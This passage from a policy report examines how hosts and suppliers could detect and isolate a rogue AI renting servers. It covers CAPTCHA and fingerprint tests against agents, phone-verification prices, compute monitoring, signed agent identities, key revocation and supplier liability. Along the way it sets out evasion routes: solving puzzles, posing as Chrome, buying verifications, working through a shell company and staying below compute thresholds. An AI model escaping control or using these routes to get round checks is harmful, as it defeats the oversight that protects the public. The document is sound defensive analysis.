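| Mouse and typing behaviour | How the visitor moves, scrolls and types | Who controls the account later |
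| Phone check | Access to a number that can receive a code | Whose number it is |
| Document check | Whether an identity document looks genuine | Whether its holder is the real customer |
| Live video check | Whether a live face matches the document | Whether that person runs the account |
| Patterns of use | What the account does after sign-up | Why it does it |

Puzzles, fingerprints and behaviour can reveal software, and tests of AI agents from 2025 and 2026 concentrate on these methods. Phone, document and video checks are meant to confirm that there is a person, so they would not expose an AI behind a shell company with a real director. A careful host would probably rely most on document and video checks, but comparable catch rates for them are hard to find.

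### Puzzles

Sites often show a CAPTCHA before they let a visitor register, log in or buy something. In 2025 *Open CaptchaWorld* tested people and AI agents on 225 puzzles of 20 types. People solved 93.3% and the best agent solved 40%. Roundtable's *Benchmarking Leading AI Agents Against CAPTCHAs* then tested three models on Google's reCAPTCHA v2. Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded 60% of the time, Gemini 2.5 Pro 56% and GPT-5 28%. Roundtable sells bot detection, so it has an interest in showing that puzzles fail.

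By mid-2026 the best model's solve rate was close to the human rate, though the two were measured on different puzzles. *HLL* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on ten families of puzzle. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 90% and the weakest model solved 9%. On harder versions of five of the families, Opus 4.6 still solved 62%.

The puzzles blocked AI models much more often when the test also checked how the model had reached its answer. In the eight puzzle families that allowed this, a correct answer counted only if the record of clicks and drags matched it. Opus 4.6's score fell from 88% to 24%, and the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 45%. The main results don't include human users, so we can't tell from them how many honest customers would fail the stricter check. Newer models have since replaced the ones tested.

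These are success rates for a single puzzle, and many sites allow several attempts. An agent that solves 45% of puzzles has about an 83% chance of solving at least one in three, if the attempts are independent. *COGNITION* (2025) took retries into account when it tested seven models on 18 types of real CAPTCHA. The models could solve puzzles that mainly required recognition, within realistic limits on time and attempts, but several types that required precision remained hard.

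Making puzzles harder also shuts out people. *GestaltBench* (2026) tested whether people and models could recognise figures hidden in images. On one family of images, people scored 69% and the best model 47%, so a sign-up form that used these images and allowed one attempt would turn away almost a third of people and still admit the model nearly half the time. The human advantage was larger on some other families, but on one the model scored 88% and people 71%.

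### Fingerprints and behaviour

A fingerprint combines details that a browser and its connection reveal, such as the browser version, screen size and network address. In early 2026 Fayolle and colleagues sent six web agents and several older kinds of bot to nine test sites with different defences, making 1,449 visits. They ran the agents in 16 combinations of model and settings. Four got through a set of free open-source defences, and ten through a set built on free tools from Cloudflare, a security company that more than a fifth of websites use. Two agents, OpenClaw and Claude for Chrome, passed every defence with at least one model.

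The sites could in principle have recognised these visitors. Fayolle and colleagues trained a classifier on all the fingerprint data, and it identified the type of visitor correctly 99.3% of the time, compared with only about 60% using network addresses alone. However, the human visits came from two of the researchers' own computers, so the test hardly measures how often the classifier would mistake an ordinary customer for a bot.

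In *FP-Agent*, Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) used a broader human sample. They ran seven browsing agents about 1,000 times each on a site where visitors booked flights, shopped and posted in a forum, and asked 56 students to do the same tasks. They scored their detector with F1, which is 1 when there are no misses or false alarms and falls as either increases. The detector scored 0.82 using only browser fingerprints, 0.999 using only typing, scrolling and mouse behaviour, and 1 using both. Cloudflare's free tools blocked only one of the seven agents.

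The detector did worse on a task that was not in its training data. Its score from behaviour alone fell to between 0.63 and 0.80, although adding browser fingerprints brought it back to at least 0.93. Wang and colleagues also trained and tested it on the same seven agents, and a rogue AI might use software that no detector had been trained on.

The perfect score does not rule out many false positives. Wang and colleagues held back a fifth of their data for testing, which would include about 109 human sessions. A detector that makes no mistakes in 109 sessions could still wrongly flag nearly 3% of people. The real uncertainty is larger, because the sessions came from a few dozen students at one university.

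Some tests can't measure false positives. Roundtable's *Benchmarking Bot Detection Systems Against Modern AI Agents* compared five detectors, including Roundtable's own, over 150 sessions each. Bots ran every session, so a detector that flagged every visitor would have scored 100%.

Behaviour can distinguish agents from people even when both get the same results. Rmus, Hardy and colleagues (2026), in *Process Matters more than Output for Distinguishing Humans from Machines*, compared 97 people with 150 agent runs on 30 short tasks, including CAPTCHAs. On 13 tasks the agents' scores were statistically indistinguishable from people's. Given a random person and a random agent, a detector based on how each task was done could pick out the agent 88% of the time, compared with 55% for a detector based only on scores and 50% for guessing.

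That advantage may not last. On three of the tasks, a model trained on more than ten million human decisions passed as human in 44% of runs, compared with 20% or less for the standard models. Three of the paper's four authors work for the company Proof of Human, so they presumably have a commercial interest in this kind of detection. *CogArena* (2026) tested agents on online psychology experiments and also found that they reproduced some human patterns and missed others. Wang and colleagues expect the behavioural signals they used to weaken as agents become more human-like.

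### What a phone-verified account costs

Many services require new customers to enter a code texted to their phone. The price of getting past this check roughly measures how much protection it gives. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025) introduced an index of what sellers charge for these verifications in 197 countries and on more than 500 platforms. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* gives average prices for the year to July 2025.

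| Country or platform | Average price of one verification |
|---|---|
| Japan | $4.93 |
| Australia | $3.24 |
| United States | $0.26 |
| United Kingdom | $0.10 |
| Russia | $0.08 |
| WhatsApp, worldwide | $1.02 |
| Telegram, worldwide | $0.89 |
| Amazon, worldwide | $0.12 |
| TikTok and LinkedIn, worldwide | $0.11 |
| X and Instagram, worldwide | $0.10 |
| Shopify, worldwide | $0.08 |

The researchers attribute the high prices in Japan and Australia to the cost of SIM cards and to rules that require photo identification. If they are right, rules for phone companies can make fake accounts on other companies' platforms much more expensive. But a platform that accepts numbers from every country gains little from Japan's rules, because people creating fake accounts can use numbers from the cheapest country. In April 2025 the UK became the first European country to pass a law against SIM farms,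 which use thousands of SIM cards to supply verifications in bulk. The index should show whether the law raises the British price.

Paying the listed price doesn't guarantee a working account. When the researchers bought verifications for American Facebook accounts, 21% of those from one large seller worked, compared with over 90% from another. Platforms therefore stop some of this trade, but a buyer could learn which sellers are reliable.

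An American verification costs 26 cents, about the same as 16 minutes of running the dollar-an-hour system that Qu and colleagues cite. An AI with an income could easily pay that, but the price can still stop one with no money, such as the agent in the PyPI case. The index mainly covers consumer platforms, so it doesn't give the price of an account at a GPU-rental firm or of passing a document check.

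### Ten rogue customers in a million

Rogue AIs would presumably be very rare among new customers, so even a good detector could flag mostly honest ones. Suppose a host receives a million sign-ups, ten of them from rogue AIs, and its detector catches 90% of rogue customers and wrongly flags 1% of honest ones. It would flag nine rogue AIs and about 10,000 honest customers, so only about one flag in 1,100 would be correct.

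The general formula for the share of flags that are correct is

p × c / (p × c + (1 − p) × f)

where p is the share of customers who are rogue, c is the share of rogue customers the detector catches and f is the share of honest customers it wrongly flags. Because p is so small here, the false positive rate matters far more than the catch rate. Raising the catch rate from 90% to 100% adds one correct flag, while halving the false positive rate removes 5,000 wrong ones.

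For half of its flags to be correct, the detector could wrongly flag only about one in 111,000 honest customers. Demonstrating that accuracy would take more than 300,000 sessions with honest customers and no false alarms. The human samples in the tests of agents are thousands of times too small to show this.

A flag can still be useful if it leads to a second check. If the host gave the flagged customers another test with the same error rates, and the two tests' mistakes were independent, about eight rogue customers and 100 honest ones would remain. The mistakes probably wouldn't be independent, though, because both tests might flag an honest customer with an unusual browser. Staff could also review each flag. At ten minutes each, 10,000 reviews would take about 1,700 hours, roughly a year's work for one person. A large host could afford that, but the reviewer would see more than a thousand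 honest customers for every rogue one and might stop looking carefully.

### When honest customers send agents

The example so far has assumed that the detector looks for rogue customers, but the tests of puzzles, fingerprints and behaviour measured how well detectors find automation. Automation was a useful warning sign when most honest customers filled in forms themselves. Millions of people now use personal agents, such as OpenAI's Dots and Meta's Muse, that can shop and register for them. *CAPTA* (Yan, Huang and Duan, 2026) cites a figure from the bot-detection company DataDome that AI agents made more than 6.6 billion web requests in a single month in the second quarter of 2026.

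Suppose 5% of the host's million sign-ups come from honest customers' agents. A perfect agent detector would flag all ten rogue AIs and no people, but it would also flag those 50,000 honest agents. Only about one in 5,000 flagged sign-ups would be a rogue AI's, and the detector would produce five times as many false alarms as the imperfect detector of rogue customers.

Some services now want agents as customers. *Proof-of-Agentness* (2026) reverses the CAPTCHA by examining whether a site can obtain evidence that a visitor is an AI agent, so that the site can reserve capacity for agents doing useful work and keep out simple scripts. A rogue AI would presumably pass that test as easily as an honest agent. Fayolle and colleagues also point out that a site may want to admit an agent booking someone a train ticket while blocking other bots.

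Yan and colleagues developed a multiple-choice test that identifies which language model an agent runs on. With ten questions, it was right 99% of the time across 25 models. But the test wouldn't distinguish a rogue AI running on a popular model from the thousands of honest agents running on the same one. It might help if it exposed an unreleased model, since no ordinary customer should have one.

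A supplier therefore needs to know which person or company authorised an agent, and whom to contact if something goes wrong. Signed agent identities are meant to provide this information by letting software prove whom it acts for. Fingerprints and puzzles can't provide it, but they remain useful against bulk abuse and for spotting visitors who falsely claim to be human.

### Checking once or watching afterwards

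A host can refuse a customer most easily at sign-up, because the customer has no server yet. But at that point the host has only a few minutes of evidence, and it has to decide about every applicant. If it monitors customers after sign-up, it can use months of evidence and act when something changes, such as a new owner or a sudden rise in computing use.

Repetition can make a weak monitor effective. If a monthly review caught only 20% of the rogue customers still present, it would find 93% of the original group within a year, though a rogue customer would still operate for five months on average before being caught. The reviews would also need a low false positive rate, because a 1% chance of a wrong flag each month would affect about 11% of honest customers over the year. These figures assume that the reviews are independent. If every review checks for the same thing, a rogue AI that passed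 the first would probably pass the others.

Sign-up checks and monitoring also miss different customers. A host might learn at sign-up that a company's documents are forged, which the company's later electricity use would not reveal. Monitoring could catch an account that an honest customer opened and an AI later took over.

*Signals in the Noise* (2026) describes traces in infrastructure as the most promising way to detect an AI that has escaped control, for anyone with access to the right data. These traces include cloud bills, payments for model access and network traffic to companies that run models for others. An agent that buys all its model access from such companies would not have to steal a model's weights or rent training hardware, so monitors that watch for stolen weights or large clusters would miss it. Customers can currently buy this access under a pseudonym. The seller would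 be better placed to notice the agent, for example from an unusual pattern of requests or costs.

### What cloud providers can measure without reading data

A cloud provider can learn something about a customer's work without reading the customer's files. *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) lists what providers can record: the hardware a customer requests and for how long, traffic between machines and to the outside, and energy use. Some providers also measure how hard each chip is working. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a proposal by Egan and Heim under which a provider would count each customer's chip-hours and issue warnings at set fractions of a legal threshold.

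Most research on these measurements tries to distinguish training a model from running one. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) assembled 93 training jobs, 59 of them disguised as something else, along with 40 jobs that ran finished models and 19 that had nothing to do with AI. With only 59 non-training jobs (the 40 plus the 19), even a perfect result could not rule out a false positive rate of about 5%.

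*Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) used signals from the power supply instead. An extra rule raised detection of one disguised kind of training to between 90% and 100%. The rule produced no false alarms because the researchers set it so that it mislabelled no genuine non-training job, and new workloads might produce some.

Distinguishing between training and running a model is useful for regulating AI developers but much less useful for finding a rogue AI, which may never train anything.

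### Large jobs split across accounts

Rules that apply above a certain amount of computing create an incentive to divide a large job into smaller ones. Banks have the same problem with customers who break up payments to stay below a reporting limit. Seferis and Fist propose a method for detecting this in AI training. It has two main steps:

1. The provider compares each job's total operations, operations per second and data rate between machines with three thresholds. A job above all three counts as training, and a job above one or two counts as potential training.
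2. The provider adds up the customer's suspect jobs over each period. It combines jobs that follow one another, and jobs that run at the same time and exchange a lot of data. If the combined computing is large or fast enough for a frontier training run, the customer goes to inspectors.

The first step uses a lower limit than the law to catch pieces of a larger job. For a legal threshold of 10²⁶ operations, Seferis and Fist suggest examining jobs from 10²⁴. They prefer false alarms to misses, which seems reasonable when only a few companies can afford such large jobs and inspectors could visit them all, but would be unworkable for a million small customers.

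The method assumes that fewer than ten providers can host the largest training runs, that they know who their customers are, and that they share reports with one another or with a regulator. If weak KYC checks let one customer appear under two names, the totals will be wrong. Seferis and Fist identify one case in which the method could fail, but it depends on training methods that nobody had shown to work at the largest scale. They conclude that detection is probably feasible based on argument, not an experiment, so there is no measured miss rate or false positive rate.

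A rogue AI would usually be far too small for this method to detect. An H100 chip can do roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, so eight of them running constantly at full speed would take about four years to reach 10²⁴ operations. Sharing reports could help more than the thresholds, because it might expose a customer who returned under other names.

### Privacy and exclusion

Every extra step at sign-up loses some honest customers. The United Nations University describes a site where the share of visitors who completed a sign-up form rose from 48% to 64% after it replaced its CAPTCHA with invisible spam detection. The CAPTCHA had apparently prevented a quarter of possible sign-ups, although some of the additional sign-ups may have been bots that it used to stop.

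Invisible checks are easier for customers but collect more data about them. The United Nations University objects that Google's reCAPTCHA gathers a detailed profile of a visitor's behaviour, including browsing history. A service could reduce the harm by using this data only to decide whether to accept a sign-up and then deleting it, though customers would have to trust the service to do so.

Behavioural checks might also exclude people who use computers in unusual ways. Someone who dictates text or uses a screen reader may produce little ordinary typing or mouse movement, and a detector trained on a few dozen undergraduates could easily mistake that person for software. Document checks exclude people without the right papers. Services can best address both problems by offering another way to pass and saving the strictest checks for customers who want a lot of computing. But small accounts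 would then be lightly checked, and one may be enough for a rogue AI that needs little computing.

Cloud monitoring could expose confidential work that businesses keep on rented machines. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) notes an objection that KYC for cloud providers conflicts with privacy rules, and questions whether monitoring the content of customers' work on the necessary scale would be legally or commercially viable. It suggests watching for unusual computing patterns instead.

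Heim and colleagues reply that oversight could rely on data that providers already hold, and that providers already have legal duties to detect and report child sexual abuse material. This answers the complaint that oversight would require reading everyone's files, but it is less convincing as a general defence, because customers who gave a host their details for billing did not necessarily agree to have them used for surveillance or shared with competitors.

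The harm from a false positive also depends on what the host does next. If it immediately closes every flagged account, the 10,000 honest customers in the example lose their servers. If it sends each flagged customer a question first, most of the honest ones lose a few minutes, but the nine rogue AIs keep running until the deadline for an answer.

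## Agent authentication: proving whose agent a customer is

Agent authentication proves cryptographically that software acts for a named operator or user. Puzzles and fingerprints can't prove this. Many agents identify themselves only with a user-agent string, a line of text that names the software behind a web request. Cloudflare argues that anyone can fake this text, and that a network address is a poor substitute because several companies may share one.

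### How an agent signs a web request

Cloudflare proposed a replacement, Web Bot Auth, in May 2025. The IETF, which sets technical standards for the internet, adopted it as a working group draft in September 2026, according to *Explaining Web Bot Auth* (Rijo, 2026). Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, set out the current version:

1. The agent's operator creates a pair of linked keys. It keeps the private key secret and uses it to make signatures. Anyone can check those signatures with the public key.
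2. The operator publishes the public key in a directory at a fixed address on its own web domain.
3. The agent signs each request with the private key. The signature covers at least the site's domain, the address of the directory, and the times at which the signature was made and will expire.
4. The site, or a company such as Cloudflare that filters its traffic, fetches the directory and checks the signature against the public key. It keeps a copy of the key for later requests.

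The check fails if anyone has altered the signed details or used a different key. If the site can't fetch the directory, it should treat the request as unverified, which is neither a pass nor a fail. Someone who copies a signature may be able to reuse it until it expires, so Meunier and Major recommend that signatures expire within 24 hours. Cloudflare suggests an expiry of about a minute.

A valid signature proves that someone holding a key published at that address signed the message. As Meunier and Major point out, it doesn't identify the agent's operator, and it isn't evidence that the agent is harmless or had permission to make the request. It also can't show whether someone has stolen the private key. *Proof-of-Agentness* adds that a simple script can use an agent's identity just as well as a language model can.

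Sometimes the named operator is only an intermediary. Amazon's Bedrock AgentCore, a platform for running agents, signs its customers' web traffic with Amazon's own key, although Rijo reports that Amazon plans to give customers separate keys. A site can therefore confirm that an agent runs on Amazon's platform without learning whose agent it is, the same gap that resellers create in hosting.

### Signed permission to buy

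AP2, Google's protocol for purchases by agents, adds evidence of the user's consent. If the user is present, the merchant signs the final order and the agent passes it to a "trusted surface", a screen that no language model may control. The user reads the order there and signs it. The signed permission contains a code calculated from the order, so if someone changes the price or the items, the code no longer matches the order.

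A user who will be away signs a set of limits in advance, such as one server at up to $50 a month. The signed limits include the agent's public key. The agent later signs a specific order with its private key, and the merchant and the payment companies check that the order fits the limits.

AP2 allows the company that provides the agent to act as a trusted party and issue permissions directly. This can weaken the evidence that the user agreed, because that evidence is then partly the company's word.

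The card networks are building similar schemes. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol and Mastercard's Agent Pay use the same foundation as Web Bot Auth. Mastercard also developed Verifiable Intent, a record of what the user authorised. PPC Land's *Mastercard and Google's new trust layer could reshape how AI buys* describes it as compatible with AP2. In April 2026 the FIDO Alliance (2026) announced that it would develop common standards from Verifiable Intent and AP2.

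| Evidence | What it proves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Web Bot Auth signature | The signer holds a key published at a particular address | Who runs the agent, and whether the key is stolen |
| Place on Cloudflare's list of signed agents | The platform behind the agent registered and accepted Cloudflare's policy | Which customer is using the platform, and why |
| AP2 permission, user present | The user, or a trusted provider, approved this order | Whether the user is honest or understood the purpose |
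| AP2 permission, user away | The order fits limits approved earlier | Whether the agent still does what the user wants |

A valid purchase can also give an agent more power than anyone intended. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents*, imagine an agent with permission to spend $20 on an isolated, read-only computing service. The payment, order and delivery are all correct, but the service comes with an administrator's credentials and access to outside networks. They propose quarantining each purchase until a separate program has checked what the purchase would let the agent do. This could stop an honest operator's agent from gaining too much power, but a rogue AI that bought its own server would have no reason to run the program.

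### A shell company that passes every check

Suppose a rogue AI works through a small bookkeeping company. The company is properly registered, and its director lent their name and asked no questions. The company's agent signs every request with a key published on the company's domain. The director has a genuine bank card and has approved a monthly hosting budget.

The agent applies to a host that requires both a signature and an AP2 permission. The signature is valid, the company is on the register, and the price is within the budget, so the host accepts. The checks correctly establish that this company's agent is buying a server with its director's consent. They can't reveal that the AI decides what the company does, and asking about the beneficial owner might not either.

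Authentication still helps after something goes wrong, because it gives hosts a shared way to identify the customer. In the earlier blocklist example, where one refusal in ten led to a listing, the AI had a 34% chance of being accepted by some host before it was listed. If signed identities made half of all refusals lead to an effective listing, that chance would fall to about 10%.

But Meunier and Major acknowledge that nothing stops an agent from abandoning one address and setting up another. A listing is more useful if it is tied to something harder to replace than a web domain, such as a company with a bank account or a verified person.

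### Tying an agent to an accountable person

An agent ID is a record that links an agent to whoever is responsible for it. *Law at the Speed of AI* proposes an independent registry in which every agent is tied to at least one identified person or company, and argues that organisations should admit only registered agents. It points out that existing protocols can show that an agent had technical permission to act but can't establish who is legally responsible. In the example, the registry would lead investigators to the bookkeeping company and perhaps its director. This improves on a bare key because the director could be questioned or prosecuted, but it wouldn't stop the first purchase.

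A personhood credential proves that its holder is a real person without revealing which one. *Clear Human Web* (2026) discusses a related idea, in which a person vouches for every program that visits a site. Collins reported in *Keeping the internet authentic* (June 2026) that browser makers and Cloudflare were working together on a way to verify legitimate visits by both people and agents.

If issuers gave each person only one credential and hosts allowed one account per credential, an AI with two human helpers could open at most two accounts at each host. This would limit how many servers it held, but two accounts might be enough for a small agent. Investigators also couldn't identify the helpers from a fully anonymous credential.

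sysdesign-wiki's *Cloudflare — Moving past bots vs. humans* (2026) summarises Cloudflare's view of the general trade-off, which is that a system for limiting use can be any two of decentralised, anonymous and accountable, but not all three. Isolation requires accountability, so a scheme designed for isolation would have to give up some anonymity or rely on central issuers.

*AgentDID* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a decentralised system. A controller creates an agent's keys and records a decentralised identifier, a name that needs no central registrar, on a blockchain. An issuer then checks claims about the agent and signs credentials for them. When another agent verifies it, the agent must sign a fresh challenge and give evidence of its current state, such as its workload. In tests on a trial version of the Ethereum blockchain, this took seconds and cost less than a dollar.

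The live check helps against an impostor who replays an old credential. But Xu and colleagues assume that the controller and the issuer act correctly, and a rogue AI or its shell company could be the controller. They also want agents that arise autonomously to manage their own identities. This is convenient for honest agents, but isolating a rogue AI requires nearly the opposite. The value of such an identity to a host would depend almost entirely on who issued the credentials and what they checked.

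### Who signs, and what happens to agents that don't

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) examined 30 agents and found that only OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent signed its requests. Twenty-one had no documented practice of disclosing by default that they were AI. Six used browser names and home or local network addresses that made them look like human visitors.

More companies have since begun signing some of their agents' requests. Google's *Authenticate requests with Web Bot Auth (experimental)* explains that Google signs some of its agent's requests and advises sites to keep checking network addresses as well. Meta began signing some requests from its personal agent, Muse, around October 12, according to a DataDome researcher quoted in *Meta's Muse agent gains a signed ID in a quiet test* (Rijo, 2026). The researcher still saw relatively few signed requests from Meta at the end of the month.

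Cloudflare checks signatures across its network, and Rijo lists Vercel, Shopify and Stytch among the companies that support the scheme. This support indicates websites' ability to check signatures, but it is unknown how many hosting companies require one from new customers.

Even a signed request often identifies only the company running the agent. In November 2026 Cloudflare described a "Hashed User ID" that lets a site act against one account behind a shared agent without blocking everyone else who uses it (*Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues*, Rijo, 2026). A host that had found one bad customer among thousands on the same platform could act against that account alone, but would still need the platform to identify the customer.

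The best evidence on how sites treat agents that can't prove their identity comes from Chen, Chen and Karray's *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web* (2026). In October 2026 they requested pages from 4,705 popular sites under various names, using the same program and network address each time. They found that 21% of sites served the program under the name of the Chrome browser but refused it under the name of ChatGPT's agent. Only 5.7% refused an unknown bot. Sites behind Cloudflare and Akamai, another company that filters web traffic, accounted for three quarters of the refusals of AI agents.

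They then took 180 pages that had refused a program calling itself Anthropic's agent and asked Anthropic's real service to fetch them. It received 77% of the pages. The real service used different software and an address that Anthropic publishes, so this is evidence for verifiable identity in general, not for signatures in particular.

An agent without such proof could avoid most refusals by lying about what it was. Depending on the network, between 61% and 69% of the refusals disappeared when the same program claimed to be Chrome. These sites were deciding whether to show a page, and a host might be more careful about renting out a server. But if hosts behaved similarly, honest agents without a recognised identity would have a reason to pass as people, and a rogue agent would be harder to notice if more of them did.

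### Refusing or limiting unsigned customers

Under Web Bot Auth, each site decides what to do about unsigned requests. Meunier and Major stress that a site can't infer anything about the sender from a missing signature, because the sender may be a person, an ordinary program or someone trying to hide. A rogue AI that presented itself as a human customer would therefore face the same checks as before the scheme existed. Authentication helps isolate a rogue AI only if suppliers refuse customers who don't authenticate or limit what those customers can do.

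In the earlier example, a host received a million sign-ups, including 50,000 from honest agents and ten from rogue AIs. Suppose four in five of the honest agents now sign and none of the rogue ones do. That leaves about 960,000 unsigned sign-ups, nearly all from people, so the host can't refuse them all. With a perfect detector for unsigned agents, it would have about 10,000 to examine, and one in 1,000 would be rogue, compared with one in 5,000 agents before any signed. If the detector also wrongly flagged 1% of people, about one in 2,000 flagged sign-ups would be rogue.

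So signing reduces the number of suspects, but mostly for a host that can already detect agents. Many honest agents will probably stay unsigned too. Loosemore (2026) warns in *Know Your Agent* that some agents will work inside a customer's own browser or app and be indistinguishable from the customer.

Loosemore proposes limiting important actions as well as checking who is asking, with measures such as spending caps and a fresh request for confirmation. Without having to detect agents, a host could cap how much computing anyone can rent before an identified person or company takes responsibility for the account. The cap would constrain an AI that needed eight GPUs, but might not affect one that needed only a single cheap server.

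The weakest-link problem remains in either case. If 180 of 200 hosts refused every unsigned customer and the other 20 kept a 5% miss rate, an unsigned AI that tried them all would still have a 64% chance of getting in somewhere. But if it applied to hosts at random, it would hold only a tenth as many servers, because nine in ten applications would go to hosts that refuse unsigned customers.

### Withdrawing a rogue agent's credentials

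Several parties could withdraw some of what an agent uses to prove its identity or pay.

| Who could act | What they could do | What limits the effect |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Remove the public key from its directory | Sites can keep accepting the key until their stored copies expire |
| Platform that signs for the agent | Stop signing its requests | Signatures already made last until they expire |
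| Cloudflare | Take the agent off its trusted list | Sites that use other services may not follow |
| Bank or card company | Block the payment method | A server already paid for keeps running |
| Registry | Cancel the agent's registration | Suppliers have to check the registry |

When an honest company loses control of its agent, the operator is the obvious party to withdraw the agent's key. In the shell-company case, the AI is in effect the operator and is unlikely to withdraw its own key, so someone else would have to do it. This favours arrangements that give a platform, a bank or a registry part of the power to withdraw keys. *Law at the Speed of AI* includes a "legal kill switch" for this purpose. AgentDID is weaker here because only someone with an authorised key can change an agent's identifier record.

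Web Bot Auth has no formal way to revoke a key. A key removed from an agent's directory keeps working at each site until the site refreshes its copy, and the sample directory in Meunier and Major's draft lets sites keep a copy for a day. They also tell sites not to discard a stored key just because the directory is unreachable, since an outage would otherwise cut off honest agents. Taking a rogue agent's domain offline could therefore take longer to stop it than removing its key. For purchases made while the user is away, AP2 recommends that permissions expire as soon as the task allows, but its main specification gives no way to cancel one early.

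Other suppliers might not hear that a key has been withdrawn, because the draft gives operators no way to alert sites about an agent and sites no way to warn each other. A host may also have checked the signature only at sign-up. Unless it checks again or receives a report, the server will keep running after the key is withdrawn.

A day's delay matters little if nobody discovers the agent for a month, but passing on the first discovery could matter a great deal. Suppose each of the 90 servers in the earlier fleet is at a different host, with an average dwell time of 30 days. If the hosts discover their bad customers independently, the AI loses one server about every eight hours. If all 90 accounts used the same signed identity and every host acted on the first report, the AI would lose the whole fleet in about eight hours, plus the time the report took to spread.

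That is the best case, because it assumes that the AI used one identity throughout and that hosts trusted each other's reports. As with any shared blocklist, a mistaken report would spread as widely as a correct one, so honest customers would need a quick way to appeal.

### Gatekeeping and loss of anonymity

Critics worry that a few large companies will decide which agents can use the web. Agent Community's *Web Bot Auth, not for agents* objects that an agent must apply, meet Cloudflare's policy and send enough traffic to get on its trusted lists. It calls this quality control for Cloudflare's customers but gatekeeping for the wider web. Cloudflare also has a commercial interest in knowing which program is visiting. According to Rijo, Cloudflare added signatures to its verification programme on the day it began testing a service that charges programs for access to pages.

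The standards groups have a similar membership. At launch, people from CVS Health, Google and OpenAI chaired the FIDO Alliance's group on agent authentication, and people from Mastercard and Visa chaired its group on payments. A small developer might reasonably expect the rules to suit larger firms.

Defenders can reply that the protocol is open, since anyone with a domain can publish a key and no site has to use Cloudflare's list. Chen and colleagues even see signatures as a remedy for gatekeeping, because a small operator could prove its identity without owning a block of network addresses.

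This reply is fair for ordinary browsing, but it weakens the case for using the scheme against rogue AIs. If anyone can get a key without a check, a host learns little from a valid key about whether to trust its holder. A body that checks applicants first becomes a gatekeeper. Several competing registries with published rules and a right of appeal would reduce that danger, but a host would then rely on the most lenient registry it accepted, as PyPI relied on the most lenient email provider.

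The loss of anonymity is harder to avoid. Meunier and Major accept that their protocol is the wrong choice for an agent trying to stay anonymous. They recommend that keys represent a company or a role rather than an individual. This protects users, but a host can't identify the person responsible from the signature alone. AP2 instead protects privacy by requiring agents to reveal only the parts of a user's permission that each company needs to check.

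As with other checks, the best approach is probably to ask for less proof where less is at stake. Someone whose agent reads a medical website has a good reason to stay anonymous, and a rogue AI gains little from reading the same page. More is at stake when a customer rents a rack of GPUs, and many business customers already give their names when they do. Small servers remain the difficult case, because dissidents and hobbyists use them too.

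## Legal duties and liability of suppliers who fail to check

Signatures and documents help only if suppliers ask for them, and many of the careless firms in the field experiments had no legal duty to ask. The law can get suppliers to check by making them liable after they have helped a wrongdoer, or by requiring checks in advance and punishing suppliers that skip them, even if no harm follows. Most of the relevant rules are American, as are most of the large cloud companies.

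### From intent to strict liability

Lawyers rank fault by what a person meant, knew or should have known. The table lists the kinds of fault from hardest to easiest to prove.

| Degree of fault | What a claimant or prosecutor must show | A real US rule |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | The supplier meant customers to use its service for the wrong | Contributory copyright infringement (*Cox v. Sony*, 2026) |
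| Knowledge | It knew the relevant facts | The crime of giving material support to a designated terrorist group |
| Wilful blindness | It thought a fact highly probable and took deliberate steps to avoid confirming it | Inducing patent infringement (*Global-Tech v. SEB*, 2011) |
| Recklessness | It disregarded a serious risk | Civil penalties for "wilful" breaches of the Bank Secrecy Act, the main anti-money-laundering law |
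| Negligence | It took less care than a reasonable firm would | A much smaller penalty under the same Act, originally up to $500 per breach |
| Strict liability | It did the forbidden thing | Civil penalties for breaking sanctions |

A supplier that acts with intent, knowledge or wilful blindness is roughly a willing supplier. A reckless supplier falls between willing and negligent. For example, a host that suspects many of its resellers are fronts but keeps accepting them is reckless, because it has ignored a risk it knew about. It may not be wilfully blind, because it may not have deliberately avoided learning any particular fact.

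An unwitting supplier can be held liable only under strict liability. The US Treasury's sanctions office can fine an American firm for serving a sanctioned customer even if the firm had no reason to know who the customer was. The maximum fine is twice the value of the transaction or a fixed sum (about $378,000 in 2025), whichever is larger. The office reduces the fine for firms that had a good compliance programme or reported themselves, but neither is a defence.

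Many export control rules apply when a seller has "knowledge", a standard that requires more than negligence even though it includes "reason to know". The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), a proposed rule for cloud companies, has a similar definition. It covers certainty and awareness of a high probability, which officials can infer if a firm consciously disregarded facts or wilfully avoided them. A host that never thought about the matter would arguably fall outside the definition, but a firm that had read the bureau's published warning signs could hardly make that argument.

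### Providers that kept serving wrongdoers

In two recent cases, the US Supreme Court ruled for companies that had kept serving customers after learning that some of those customers were breaking the law.

*Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023) arose from a 2017 attack on an Istanbul nightclub. A victim's family sued Twitter, Facebook and Google, arguing that the companies knew the terrorist group ISIS used their platforms and did too little to remove it. The family relied on a statute that lets victims sue anyone who aids and abets an act of international terrorism by knowingly providing substantial assistance. The US Supreme Court unanimously held that the allegations, even if true, did not show that the companies had aided and abetted ISIS in that attack. It reasoned that the companies had treated ISIS like any other user and that their link to the attack was remote.

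The court added that the family had identified no duty to cut off customers after discovering their illicit use of a service. Even if such a duty existed, breaking it would not have made the companies' distant inaction aiding and abetting. The court left room for liability where a supplier provides a routine service in an unusual way, or sells something so dangerous that selling it to a terrorist group amounts to helping with a foreseeable attack. It is an open question whether a rack of AI chips could ever count as that dangerous.

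The facts of *Cox v. Sony* looked worse for the provider. Cox sells internet access, and the music companies that sued it relied on more than 163,000 notices of infringement by its customers. The companies argued that Cox kept repeat infringers to protect its subscription revenue while cutting off customers who didn't pay, according to Harness IP's *The Supreme Court Narrows Contributory Copyright Liability for ISPs* (2026). A jury awarded them $1 billion.

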